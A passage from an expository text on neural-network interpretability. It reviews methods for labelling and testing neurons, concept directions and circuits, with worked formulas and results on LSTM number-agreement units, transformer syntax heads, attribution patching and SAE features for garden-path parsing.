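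A neuron can fail this test even if its label is correct, because the test requires more than many of the labels describe. If a neuron's activation is 5 on every year and 0 on everything else, the label "years" describes exactly when it fires. But its activation is the same on 2023 and 2000, so swapping it changes nothing and its IIA on the year task is 0. To pass, the neuron would need to encode *which* year the sentence mentions. A fairer test of "years" would swap in the neuron's activation from a sentence without a year and check whether the model stops treating the word as a year. Huang and colleagues also point out that neurons with the same vague label may do different jobs. One neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect a number and another might compare two numbers.

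The finding that single neurons fail doesn't depend on GPT-4. Even the neurons with the highest correlation had to be swapped in large groups. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so 20% of a layer is 1,280 neurons. This suggests that the model spreads the identity of a number or a place over many neurons, which fits the argument for labelling directions rather than single neurons.

A neuron may contribute to the answer even if swapping it alone does not change the answer. When a researcher swaps one neuron, the rest of the layer keeps its activations for 2023, and these outweigh the evidence for 2000. IIA measures only whether the final answer changes, so a small shift towards 2001 scores the same as no shift. Measuring how much the probability of 2001 rises would test a single neuron more sensitively.

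By the estimate above, removing four channels more than halved the number of ski resorts recognised, so the image results look more favourable to small groups of units. But making a prediction wrong is easier than changing it to a specified answer, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether image channels are better units than language-model neurons.

### Connecting a concept to a decision

Another approach starts from a concept instead of a labelled neuron, and measures how strongly that concept affects a given decision. The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018. It uses a concept activation vector $v$, like the "stripes" direction described earlier, which points from examples without the concept towards examples with it.

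TCAV asks whether a small step in this direction raises the score of a class. Let $h(x)$ be the layer's activations on image $x$, and let $g_k(h)$ be the score that the rest of the network gives class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept on that image is

$$S_k(x) = \nabla g_k\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla g_k$ lists how much the class score changes per unit of change in each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ on which the sensitivity is positive:

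$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{\text{number of images in } X_k \text{ with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in } X_k}$$

If moving towards "red" raises the network's fire-engine output on 90 of 100 fire-engine photographs, the concept's score is 0.9. Freiesleben reports that Kim and colleagues found that colours such as red affected the classification of fire engines, and that one network associated aprons with women. He takes such results as evidence that networks learn some human concepts, though he doubts that single units represent them.

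TCAV gives evidence about whether the network uses a concept, which a probe's accuracy cannot. But the TCAV score counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept that raises the class score of every image by a tiny amount gets a perfect 1. The concept vector can also represent something correlated with the concept. In Freiesleben's example, if the basketballs are the only orange objects among the training images, the "basketball" vector may represent "orange" instead.

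Using only the sign of the sensitivity causes a problem in the last hidden layer, where the class score is usually just a weighted sum, $g_k(h) = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The gradient is then $w_k$ on every image, so the sensitivity is always $w_k \cdot v$ and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A random direction scores 1 about half the time, so a high score means little until the researcher has compared it with scores for vectors trained on random groups of images.

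### How much of the decision the concepts explain

TCAV can show that red matters when a network classifies an image as a fire engine, but not how much of the decision red leaves unexplained. Kumar and Ahuja studied methods that try to explain the whole decision by finding a few concept directions for each class, without labelled examples, and giving each direction an importance. A user might learn, for instance, that "ladder" and "red panel" count most towards "fire engine". Kumar and Ahuja call such an explanation faithful if someone could use it to reproduce the model's outputs.

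Testing this requires a surrogate, a procedure that turns the concepts back into class scores. Theirs, called SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by its importance and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}(h)$$

Here $p_{i,k}(h)$ is the strength of class $i$'s concept $k$, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the reconstructed score for class $i$. A reader of the explanation would have to do roughly this calculation.

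Two earlier surrogates do much more calculation, and can reach the right answer by steps that users don't see. The surrogate for a method called ICE rebuilds the layer's activations from the concepts and passes them through the model's own final layer, without ever using the importances. The surrogate for ConceptSHAP trains an extra network, with about a million parameters in this experiment, to help rebuild the activations.

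To show the problem, Kumar and Ahuja tested the surrogates on explanations whose quality they already knew. The perfect explanation used the weights of the model's final layer. They then made the importances random, and finally the directions as well. The table shows how often each surrogate chose the same class as the model:

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
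|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ICE's surrogate gives a perfect result even when the importances are meaningless. ConceptSHAP's does best when the whole explanation is random, probably because its extra network can learn the answer from almost any set of directions. So the gap between explanation and model disappears when the surrogate is too powerful. Choosing the same class is a weak test too, since SURF still scores 97.5% with random importances. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also measure how much probability the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes:

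$$\text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

averaged over images, where $p_i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ are the probabilities that the model and the surrogate give class $i$. With random importances this error jumps from 0 to 0.86, out of a maximum of 1.

SURF succeeds in this test partly because its formula has the same form as the final layer, from which the perfect explanation comes. The test still rules out the other two surrogates.

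Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to evaluate seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Same class as the model | Probability error | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 | 0.07 |
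| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.93 | 0.00 |

Four methods almost always predict the same class as the model, but none comes close to reproducing its full output. Even the sparse autoencoder distributes about a fifth of the probability differently from the model. On a different task, estimating age from a photograph of a face, the autoencoder's reconstruction differed from the model's estimate by 3.7 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO.

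The scale of the importances can't explain the low rank correlations. Not all of these methods' importances were designed to be added up in this way, and doubling every importance would change the probabilities without making the explanation less informative. But doubling them would leave the order of the classes unchanged. Kumar and Ahuja suggest a better explanation for most of the methods: these methods find each class's concepts only on images of that class, so there is no reason to expect the "fire engine" concepts to give sensible values on a photograph of a cat.

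As concepts were added, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while several other methods barely improved or got worse on at least one measure. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only with few concepts, although its creators had claimed a general advantage based on a deletion test.

These explanations cover an easy case, because only a single weighted sum separates the last hidden layer from the output. Kumar and Ahuja limit SURF to this layer because a weighted sum cannot represent the nonlinear computation that follows earlier layers. For units in those earlier layers, researchers still need interventions to find out how later layers use them.

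## Number and syntax units in a recurrent language model

A unit deserves the rule label "store the subject's number until its verb" only if it stores the number, keeps it unchanged when other nouns come in between, and uses it at the verb. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for single units that do all three. They found two, and a third unit that seems to control when those two store and release a number.

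They studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network that was the usual choice for text before transformers. Gulordava and colleagues had trained it on Wikipedia in 2018, only to predict the next word. It has two hidden layers of 650 units each.

### Sentences that separate the possible rules

An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject in number, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". Copying the last noun's number also gets most verbs right, because that noun is the subject in the overwhelming majority of English sentences, as Linzen and Baroni point out in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020). In 2016 Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM specifically to predict the number of the next verb, and it was right more than 99% of the time. We can infer little about which rule the network followed from that figure, but much more from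 its 82% accuracy on sentences with four misleading nouns before the verb.

The possible rules give different answers once another noun comes between the subject and the verb:

| Beginning of the sentence | Agree with the subject | Copy the last noun | Copy the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | greets | greets | greets |
| The boys near the car | greet | greets | greet |
| The boy near the cars | greets | greet | greets |
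| The boy says that the girls near the car | greet | greets | greets |

Lakretz and colleagues built sentences like those in the first three rows, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural. They counted the network as correct if it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The intact network scored 92.0% on sentences like "The boys near the car" and 87.2% on sentences like "The boy near the cars". Matching the verb to the last noun would have scored close to zero on both.

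However, a model that only copied the first noun's number would have scored 100%, because all the constructed sentences begin with the subject. This explanation is realistic, given the evidence Linzen and Baroni cite that LSTMs give too much weight to the first noun. Ruling it out requires sentences like the one in the last row, which the 2019 tests did not include.

### How one unit can hold a number

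Each LSTM unit has a memory, which it updates at every word:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

$C_t$ is the memory after word $t$, and $\tilde{C}_t$ is the candidate new content, with values between −1 and 1. The rest of the network receives the activation $h_t$. The other three quantities are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each word. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory to pass on.

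Lakretz and colleagues worked out how the gates would have to behave for a unit to store a subject's number, and then compared this with the real gates. For the plural unit, number 776, the ideal sequence on "The boys near the car greet" would look like this (the values are illustrative):

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Memory | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
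| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 1 |

At "boys", the forget gate clears the memory and the input gate lets in the new value. Over the next three words the gates reverse, so the memory stays the same whatever the candidate value is. If the input gate had been open at "car", the memory would have become −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1, which would have almost erased the plural. The output gate opens at "car" because the network has to predict the verb next. The activation is then tanh(−0.9), or about −0.72.

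The stored value and the unit's output weights to plural verbs are both negative, so their product raises the probability of "greet". Its weights to singular verbs are positive. Lakretz and colleagues examined two arbitrary units for comparison and found no such separation between singular and plural verbs in their weights. Unit 988 does the same for singular subjects as this unit does for plural ones.

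The real gates followed this pattern, except that the input gate stayed partly open at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun carries the number. The late closing may also explain why the singular unit's memory can fall below −1, since one write into an empty memory cannot take it that far.

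### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

Lakretz and colleagues found the two units by setting each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measuring the network's accuracy on number agreement again. Only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the harder sentences, in which the two nouns differ in number.

| Subject | Intervening noun | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
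|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Singular | Singular | 99.2% | – | – |

A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%. The pattern was similar when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The boy near the cars kindly greets". Neither unit mattered for short sentences such as "The boy greets". But when only a phrase like "openly and deliberately" separated the subject from the verb, removing unit 776 cut accuracy on plural subjects from 99.3% to 79.2%. So distance alone can make the unit necessary, even without a second noun.

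Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 lowered it only for singular ones. General damage from the ablation would have lowered accuracy for both. The difference is good evidence for calling them "plural" and "singular" units rather than, say, "agreement" units.

The ablation result alone would also be consistent with unit 776 favoring plural verbs equally in every sentence, since removing it would then cause errors only where the verb should be plural. The gates' behavior rules this out, because the unit stores its value after plural subjects but not after singular ones. An interchange intervention with "The boy near the car" would have tested the label more directly, but zero ablation probably has nearly the same effect here, since the plural unit's memory should be near zero after a singular subject.

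Accuracy fell to about 50% rather than to zero. A network that used only a last-noun rule would get almost every sentence like "The boys near the car" wrong, so some information about the subject must survive. After a singular subject, for example, the plural unit's inactivity is still a clue, even with the singular unit gone.

On sentences taken from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. A researcher who had used only such sentences might have missed unit 988.

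### Units that follow the last noun

The network still did well on the short sentences after each ablation, so it must also carry number elsewhere. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from all units except 776 and 988. They trained it on the network's state at the subject and tested it at every later word, using only sentences whose two nouns differ in number.

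The probe worked for several words, but its AUC fell to zero around the second noun, meaning it was reliably wrong. This happened because the units it relied on had switched to encoding the number of the second noun. If the information had faded instead, the AUC would have fallen to 0.5.

Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Like units 776 and 988, each has output weights that separate singular from plural verbs. Removing all ten hurt agreement in the easier sentences more than removing random sets of ten units did. The network therefore copies the last noun's number as well as using the long-range store, and after "The boys near the car" the two methods predict different verb forms.

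This makes it harder to judge a unit's label from the network's answers. Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the network produced the wrong verb, and they suspect that the short-range units interfered. If so, a wrong verb is not evidence against the label "plural" for unit 776. A right verb in a short sentence doesn't support the label either, since the short-range units could have supplied the number.

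### Finding syntax units from open phrases

The gates of the number units have to open and close at the right words, which depends on the structure of the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units that reflect structure. As a measure they used syntactic depth, the number of phrases that have begun but not yet ended at each word:

| Ten | really | ecstatic | cousins | of | four | teachers | are | quickly | laughing |
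|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The count drops from 6 to 2 at "are" because the long subject has ended. Depth tends to rise with a word's position in the sentence, so a unit that merely counted words could seem to track it. To prevent this, Lakretz and colleagues selected 4,033 words that evenly covered every combination of depths 3 to 8 and positions 7 to 12. They then predicted the depth $d_t$ from the activations $h_t$ of all the units by choosing weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

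$$\sum_t (d_t - b - w \cdot h_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variance in depth on held-out data. Lakretz and colleagues gave the label "syntax unit" to the few units whose weights were more than three standard deviations from the average.

A unit can have a large weight even if the model does not use it, and weight can be divided among correlated units in different ways. Lakretz and colleagues therefore also removed all the syntax units together and compared the effect with that of removing each of 1,000 random groups of the same size. Removing the syntax units reduced agreement accuracy significantly more in three of the four harder conditions they report. In the fourth, which had plural subjects in sentences like "The boys near the car greet", the difference was borderline (p = 0.052).

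Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights and by far the clearest behaviour. Its memory rises from the subject to the main verb and drops sharply straight afterwards, even when two adverbs or a phrase like "near the car" separate the subject from the verb. This also happens when the subject has a relative clause with its own verb. In "The boy that likes the girls greets", the memory drops after "greets" and not at "likes".

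This behaviour overlaps with syntactic depth, which also falls when a long subject ends, but the label "the main verb is still to come" describes it better. The evidence is weaker for sentences with relative clauses, because Lakretz and colleagues made those sentences only to plot the unit's memory and left them out of the ablations.

### The connections from unit 1150

In an LSTM, each unit's activation feeds into the gates of other units at the next word. If 1150 controls the number units, its connections to their gates should stand out. Lakretz and colleagues scaled each connection by how active the sending unit becomes, then measured how far 1150's connections lie from the average, in standard deviations:

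| Connection from 1150 | To the plural unit (776) | To the singular unit (988) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

A gate adds up its weighted inputs and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the other inputs cancel out, the gate is at 0.5. An extra input of +3 moves it to 0.95, and an extra −3 moves it to 0.05. Unit 1150 is positive from the subject to the verb, and during that time it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored grammatical number. After the verb, it turns negative and pushes each gate the other way, so the old number can be erased and a new one stored.

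The singular and plural units also tend to close each other's gates, because the connections between them are positive but their activations are negative while they hold a number. This makes it less likely that both signals reach the output together.

The case for a control role is strong because the evidence comes from separate analyses. The depth prediction used no information about agreement, yet the unit it identified has extreme connections to the two units found by ablation. With 1,300 units in the network, this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

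The connections show what unit 1150 can do, but not how much the number units depend on it. When Lakretz and colleagues removed each of the 1,300 units in turn, removing 1150 did not consistently reduce agreement accuracy to chance, so other units must be able to perform part of its function. A sharper test would force 1150 to a negative value at "near" in "The boys near the car" and check whether unit 776 stops storing the plural and the network then predicts "greets".

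The evidence for calling the other units "syntax units" is much weaker, and consists of little more than their large weights in a regression. Lakretz and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in these units' memories and no clear connections between them and the number units. They may do other syntactic work, or something that is not syntactic. The group ablation doesn't settle this, since unit 1150 was in the group and could have caused much of the damage.

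### Other trained networks

Labels found in one network may not carry over to another. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the search in an Italian LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained, and in 19 copies that they trained themselves from different random starting points. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit for agreement had the expected gate pattern. Lakretz and colleagues also found units that carry gender from a noun to a later adjective.

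The division into a plural unit and a singular unit was less stable. In seven of the networks, the top unit stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. In Gulordava's Italian network this was unit 815. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% on plural subjects with a singular noun in between, and from 98% to 95% on singular subjects with a plural noun in between. Removing a single unit did not lower accuracy to chance in any of the 20 networks, but removing the top two did so on average for plural subjects.

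When Lakretz and colleagues removed more units, accuracy on those plural subjects fell to around 10%. Without the stored number, the networks predicted a singular verb by default. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) had reported signs of a singular default in the English LSTM too, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports that plural features affect the verb more than singular ones in a small transformer. This complicates the label of unit 988, because if singular is the default, the unit may be needed mainly to keep a plural noun between the subject and the verb from changing the prediction. That would fit the ablation results, in which removing the unit did little harm when both nouns were singular.

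### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

If only a few units can store a number over a distance, the network should fail when it has to hold two at once. The 2020 study tested this prediction with Italian sentences, given here in translation:

| Sentence | Verb tested | Result when the two subjects differ in number |
|---|---|---|
| The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | knows | Almost no errors |
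| The son that the boy observes avoids | observes | Many errors, but better than chance |
| The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | loves | Worse than chance |
| The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | avoids | Better than chance |

In the top sentence, the first subject's verb comes before the second subject. Unit 815 returned to its baseline after "says" and then stored the number of "friend", so it does not simply copy the number of the first noun in the sentence. The 2019 sentences left that possibility open. In the nested sentences, the unit held the number of "son" past the inner verb, so it also does not simply hold a number until the next verb.

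The model failed on "loves", as the researchers had predicted. Their prediction is impressive because a general difficulty with distance would have caused the opposite result, since "avoids" is further from its subject than "loves" is. The short-range units can supply the number when "observes" directly follows "boy", but in the longer sentence "fathers" comes between them.

Linzen and Baroni attribute the inner agreement errors to these short-range units, which encode the wrong number after a noun like "fathers". Lakretz and colleagues instead attribute the worse-than-chance result to the outer subject, whose number the long-range units still store. The second explanation fits the results better, because errors were most frequent when the two subjects differed in number.

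The study also tested 61 Italian students on such sentences, measuring how often they missed an agreement error. Like the network, the students did worse on the inner verb than on the outer one. But they stayed just above chance on the longest nested sentences (p = 0.028). *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that participants in this kind of experiment had substantial training with examples, instructions and feedback. The network had no such preparation, which makes the human advantage harder to interpret.

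Nested sentences of this length are rare in ordinary text, so the network might have seen too few of them in training. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained six types of recurrent network on an artificial language with much more nesting. All six generalized to longer distances than they had seen in training, but none generalized systematically to deeper nesting, so more nested examples help only up to a point. In one of the LSTMs, a single unit encoded the grammatical number of three nouns at once, so a label that mentioned only one subject would misdescribe it.

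The problem also occurs in transformers. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021) tested four of them in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. The models were nearly perfect when the inner verb was next to its subject, but fell below chance when three words separated the two. Transformers don't have an LSTM's limited memory, so a shortage of long-range units may not fully explain the LSTM's failure.

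### A grammatical rule or a limited store

Lakretz and colleagues concluded in 2019 that superficial heuristics cannot fully explain agreement in the LSTM. Linzen and Baroni go further, saying that its units implement a genuine syntax-based rule. Considerable evidence supports this. The long-range units retain the subject's grammatical number across other nouns, and in the Italian network across another verb. In the English network, the unit that seems to control them tracks the main verb across several constructions.

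The 2020 study concludes more cautiously that the mechanism does not support genuine recursive processing. A general agreement rule would treat the inner and outer subjects the same way, but these networks use the long-range store for the outer subject and rely largely on a last-noun heuristic for the inner one.

Limited memory alone would not prove that a network lacks the agreement rule. People also fail when they have to keep track of too many subjects whose verbs haven't appeared yet, and few linguists would say that they don't know how agreement works. The kind of error matters more. A network that followed the rule but had lost the inner subject's number would have to guess, and would score about 50%. The LSTM scored below 50% because it usually gave the inner verb the outer subject's number.

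The label "store the subject's number until its verb" implies that the stored number affects only that verb, but in the nested sentences it also seems to affect any verb in between. A more accurate label for unit 815 would be "hold the outer subject's number until the outer verb, and favour verbs of that number throughout".

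## Parsing features and agreement circuits in transformers

A transformer can look up the subject's number at the subject's position when it predicts the verb, instead of carrying the number forward in memory as the LSTM does. Two kinds of component perform this lookup together.

At position $t$, an attention head gives every position $i$ up to and including $t$ a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is

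$$\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, V x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the list of activations at position $i$ and the matrix $V$ determines what the head copies from it. Each neuron in the feed-forward part, also known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), responds to a pattern in the activations at one position and adds a fixed vector to them, scaled by its own activation.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, describe the minimum a network must do to make a verb agree with its subject. It has to recognise the subject's number, carry that information to the position where the network predicts the verb, and make the matching verb form more likely. Neurons suit the first and last steps, and an attention head suits the middle one. In "The keys to the cabinet", neurons at "keys" could detect a plural noun, a head could copy this information to "cabinet",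 and neurons there could raise the probability of "are". The label "keep the subject's number until its verb" would describe the whole circuit, while each unit would need a narrower label, such as "plural noun".

### Heads that attend to the subject

Attention weights are easy to inspect, so a head can be labeled by the tokens it attends to. Ryu and Lewis (2021) identified four heads in GPT-2 small that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether the model depends on these heads.

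They used 48 sentence beginnings such as "The flower by the bed is", and compared two possible next words: "blooming", which suits the flower, and "made", which suits the bed. If $P$ is the probability of "blooming" when these are the only choices, then

$$\sigma = \frac{P(\text{The flower by the bed is}) - P(\text{The bed is})}{P(\text{The flower is}) - P(\text{The bed is})}$$

is 1 if the model treats the flower as the subject and 0 if it treats the bed as the subject. The average was 0.94. Timkey and Linzen then forced all four heads to attend only to "bed" from the verb. If these heads determined the subject, $\sigma$ should have fallen below 0.5, but it fell only to 0.72.

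Timkey and Linzen also did the same to random sets of four other heads. The random heads had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12% of 100,000 simulations, too often to conclude that the subject heads have an unusual effect. On a second measure, which covers the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%. They suggest that the model may also store the information elsewhere, or that the heads mattered earlier in training and their attention pattern is left over from then.

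The result concerns the meaning of the sentence more than its agreement, because a head that attends back from "is" acts after the model has chosen "is" over "are". To influence that choice, a head would have to attend back from the word before the verb.

### Estimating effects from gradients

A model has few enough attention heads for researchers to test them one at a time, as *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) does to compare agreement heads across languages. It has far more SAE features. Even Pythia-70m, a very small open model, has several SAEs per layer, each with 32,768 features. Ablating every feature separately would take one run of the model for each feature on each sentence.

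Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that also supplies the gradients for training. Let $a$ be a unit's activation and $m$ a measure of the output, such as the difference between the probabilities of two words. The estimated effect of the activation, compared with setting it to zero, is the activation times the gradient:

$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

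With an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, the estimate is that ablating the unit would lower $m$ by 2.

This estimate is exact only if the gradient stays the same as $a$ falls to zero. Suppose $m$ rises by 1 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $a = 4$ the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, although ablating the unit would lower $m$ by 1. *AtP* (2024) found many missed effects of this kind in attention. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on one word, a small change in its input barely moves the weight, but a large change can move it to another word.

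Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), its estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects of swapping activations and accounted for only 27% of their variance. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error on GPT-2 to four components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the estimates with a term for the curvature.

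A common improvement is to average the gradient over several points between 0 and $a$. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the interval and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/4, and multiplying by 4 gives the correct effect of 1. But even a perfect estimate of each unit's effect would miss units that can substitute for one another. Attribution patching therefore supplies candidates, and researchers have to intervene on them to find out what they do.

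### Features for garden-path sentences

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used this method to find SAE features that affect how a model parses an ambiguous sentence. "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, which makes the bill the thing signed, or with "was", which makes "the bill" the start of a new clause and leaves what the politician signed unnamed. Linguists call a sentence that continues in the less expected way a garden-path sentence, because it first leads the reader to the wrong structure.

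Hanna and Mueller used 24 sentences of this type and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" can be what the guitarist knew or the start of a clause such as "the song was too long". They excluded a third type because both of the chosen continuations were improbable. For each sentence, they also made two unambiguous versions by changing the verb. For example, "rejected" needs an object, so "the bill" must be its object, whereas "arrived" can't take one. Pythia-70m's predictions shifted in the right direction when the verb changed. On the ambiguous sentences, they favored the object reading after "signed" and the new-clause reading after "knew".

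Attribution patching, with averaged gradients, picked out 65 features that strongly affected this preference in the "signed" sentences and 155 in the "knew" sentences. Hanna and Mueller labelled them all by hand. Some examples:

| Layer and feature | Label | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 4/14907 | Ends of subordinate clauses | Object, if it fires at "bill"; new clause, if it fires at "signed" |
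| 4/8505 | Object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases | Object |
| 3/835 | Subjects of embedded clauses | New clause |
| 0/8234 | The word "the" | Neither, going by the label |

The syntactic features were mostly in the later layers, but the great majority of features were in the embeddings or first two layers and fired on a single word. The feature for "the" affected the model's choice even though both readings contain the word. Hanna and Mueller could recognise no pattern in other features. So the model's preference depends on a mixture of syntactic features and cues unrelated to sentence structure.

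### Changing the reading

To test the labels, Hanna and Mueller changed three groups of features at once. In the "signed" sentences, they set the subject features to a high activation and the object features to zero at "bill". They also turned the clause-end features on at "signed" and off at "bill". These changes should all favour the new-clause reading, and the model switched from preferring the comma to preferring "was". The opposite changes reversed its preference on the "knew" sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The results were the same on a larger set of nearly 16,000 sentences.

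Random features are a weak control, because Hanna and Mueller chose the labelled features for their estimated effect on this preference. The estimates also showed the direction of each effect in advance. A stronger control would change equally influential features that have no syntactic label. Still, the directions make sense given the labels, since features labelled as subjects favour "was" and those labelled as objects favour the comma. The labels are not fully independent of these effects, because Hanna and Mueller also looked at which next words a feature affects when they wrote its label.

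The same experiment on Gemma-2-2b shows why the absolute probabilities of the two continuations matter. After the intervention on the "knew" sentences, the model gave a full stop a higher probability than "was", as predicted. But those probabilities were only 0.4% and about one in a billion. Nearly all the probability was on other words, so the intervention probably did more than switch the model from one reading to the other.

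Hanna and Mueller also asked whether the model represents both readings at once. On the ambiguous sentences, features for both readings had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of the features for each reading were active. If the model used only one reading per sentence, but switched between readings across sentences, these two shares could add up to at most 100%. They add up to more, so features for both readings must be active together in at least some sentences.

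A probe for the relation between the verb and the last noun also gave both readings some probability, but it usually did this on unambiguous sentences too, so it adds little evidence that both readings are active. Hanna and Mueller point out that having both readings active does not mean that the model recognises the ambiguity.

Gemma-2-2b also used the syntactic features more narrowly than their labels suggest. Hanna and Mueller gave it complete sentences with questions, such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and "Did the boy feed the chicken?" It answered better than chance, but the features that mattered for its answers hardly overlapped with those for parsing (an IoU of 0% and 0.2% for the two sentence types), and changing the parsing features barely affected the answers. The label "object noun" may therefore describe a feature's effect on the next word well without helping much to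 explain how the model answers a question about who did what.

### What circuit faithfulness of 3.48 and 0.20 means

These features are only part of the mechanism. To measure how large a part, Hanna and Mueller calculated circuit faithfulness, which compares the circuit on its own with the whole model:

$$F = \text{average of } \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

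Here $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two continuations, and "nothing" means the model with all features set to zero. A circuit that behaves like the whole model scores 1. The circuit for the "knew" sentences scored 0.20, so it reproduces a fifth of the model's behaviour. The circuit for the "signed" sentences scored 3.48, which is also poor, because it exaggerates the model's behaviour more than threefold. Hanna and Mueller think this circuit lacks many features that favour the object reading and counteract the others in the whole model. Because the score is an average of ratios, a few sentences with a denominator close to zero could also inflate it.

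The scores are inflated because the circuits included all features in the embeddings and first layer without counting them toward circuit size. Even so, a circuit would need many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m, and over a thousand in Gemma-2-2b, to score close to 1. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these features influence the parse, but not that the 65 or 155 features fully explain how the model parses the sentence.

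Labelling a complete circuit by hand would be too much work, and Hanna and Mueller found that language models label syntactic features poorly. Automated methods like that of Bills and colleagues tended to describe the words or topics that activate a feature instead of their place in the sentence. This seriously limits their use for labelling rules. If a feature fires at the ends of clauses about politics, a model may well label it "politics", and that label could get a good score on ordinary text.

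### Does one direction work in many constructions?

The garden-path labels come from two sentence types, but a rule of grammar should cover more than that. The filler-gap dependency is a good test because it occurs in sentences that look very different. In "I know who the man liked", "who" (the filler) stands for the object of "liked", and the gap is the empty place after the verb. With "that" in place of "who", the sentence needs an object there, such as "him". *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) writes the proposed rule as a variable, "filler present", which is 1 or 0 and determines whether the model expects a gap.

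Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for a direction that carries this variable in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of interchange intervention that swaps only one direction of a layer's activations. If $h_b$ are the activations on the base sentence, $h_s$ those on the source sentence and $w$ a direction of length 1, the new activations are

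$$h' = h_b + (w \cdot h_s - w \cdot h_b)\, w$$

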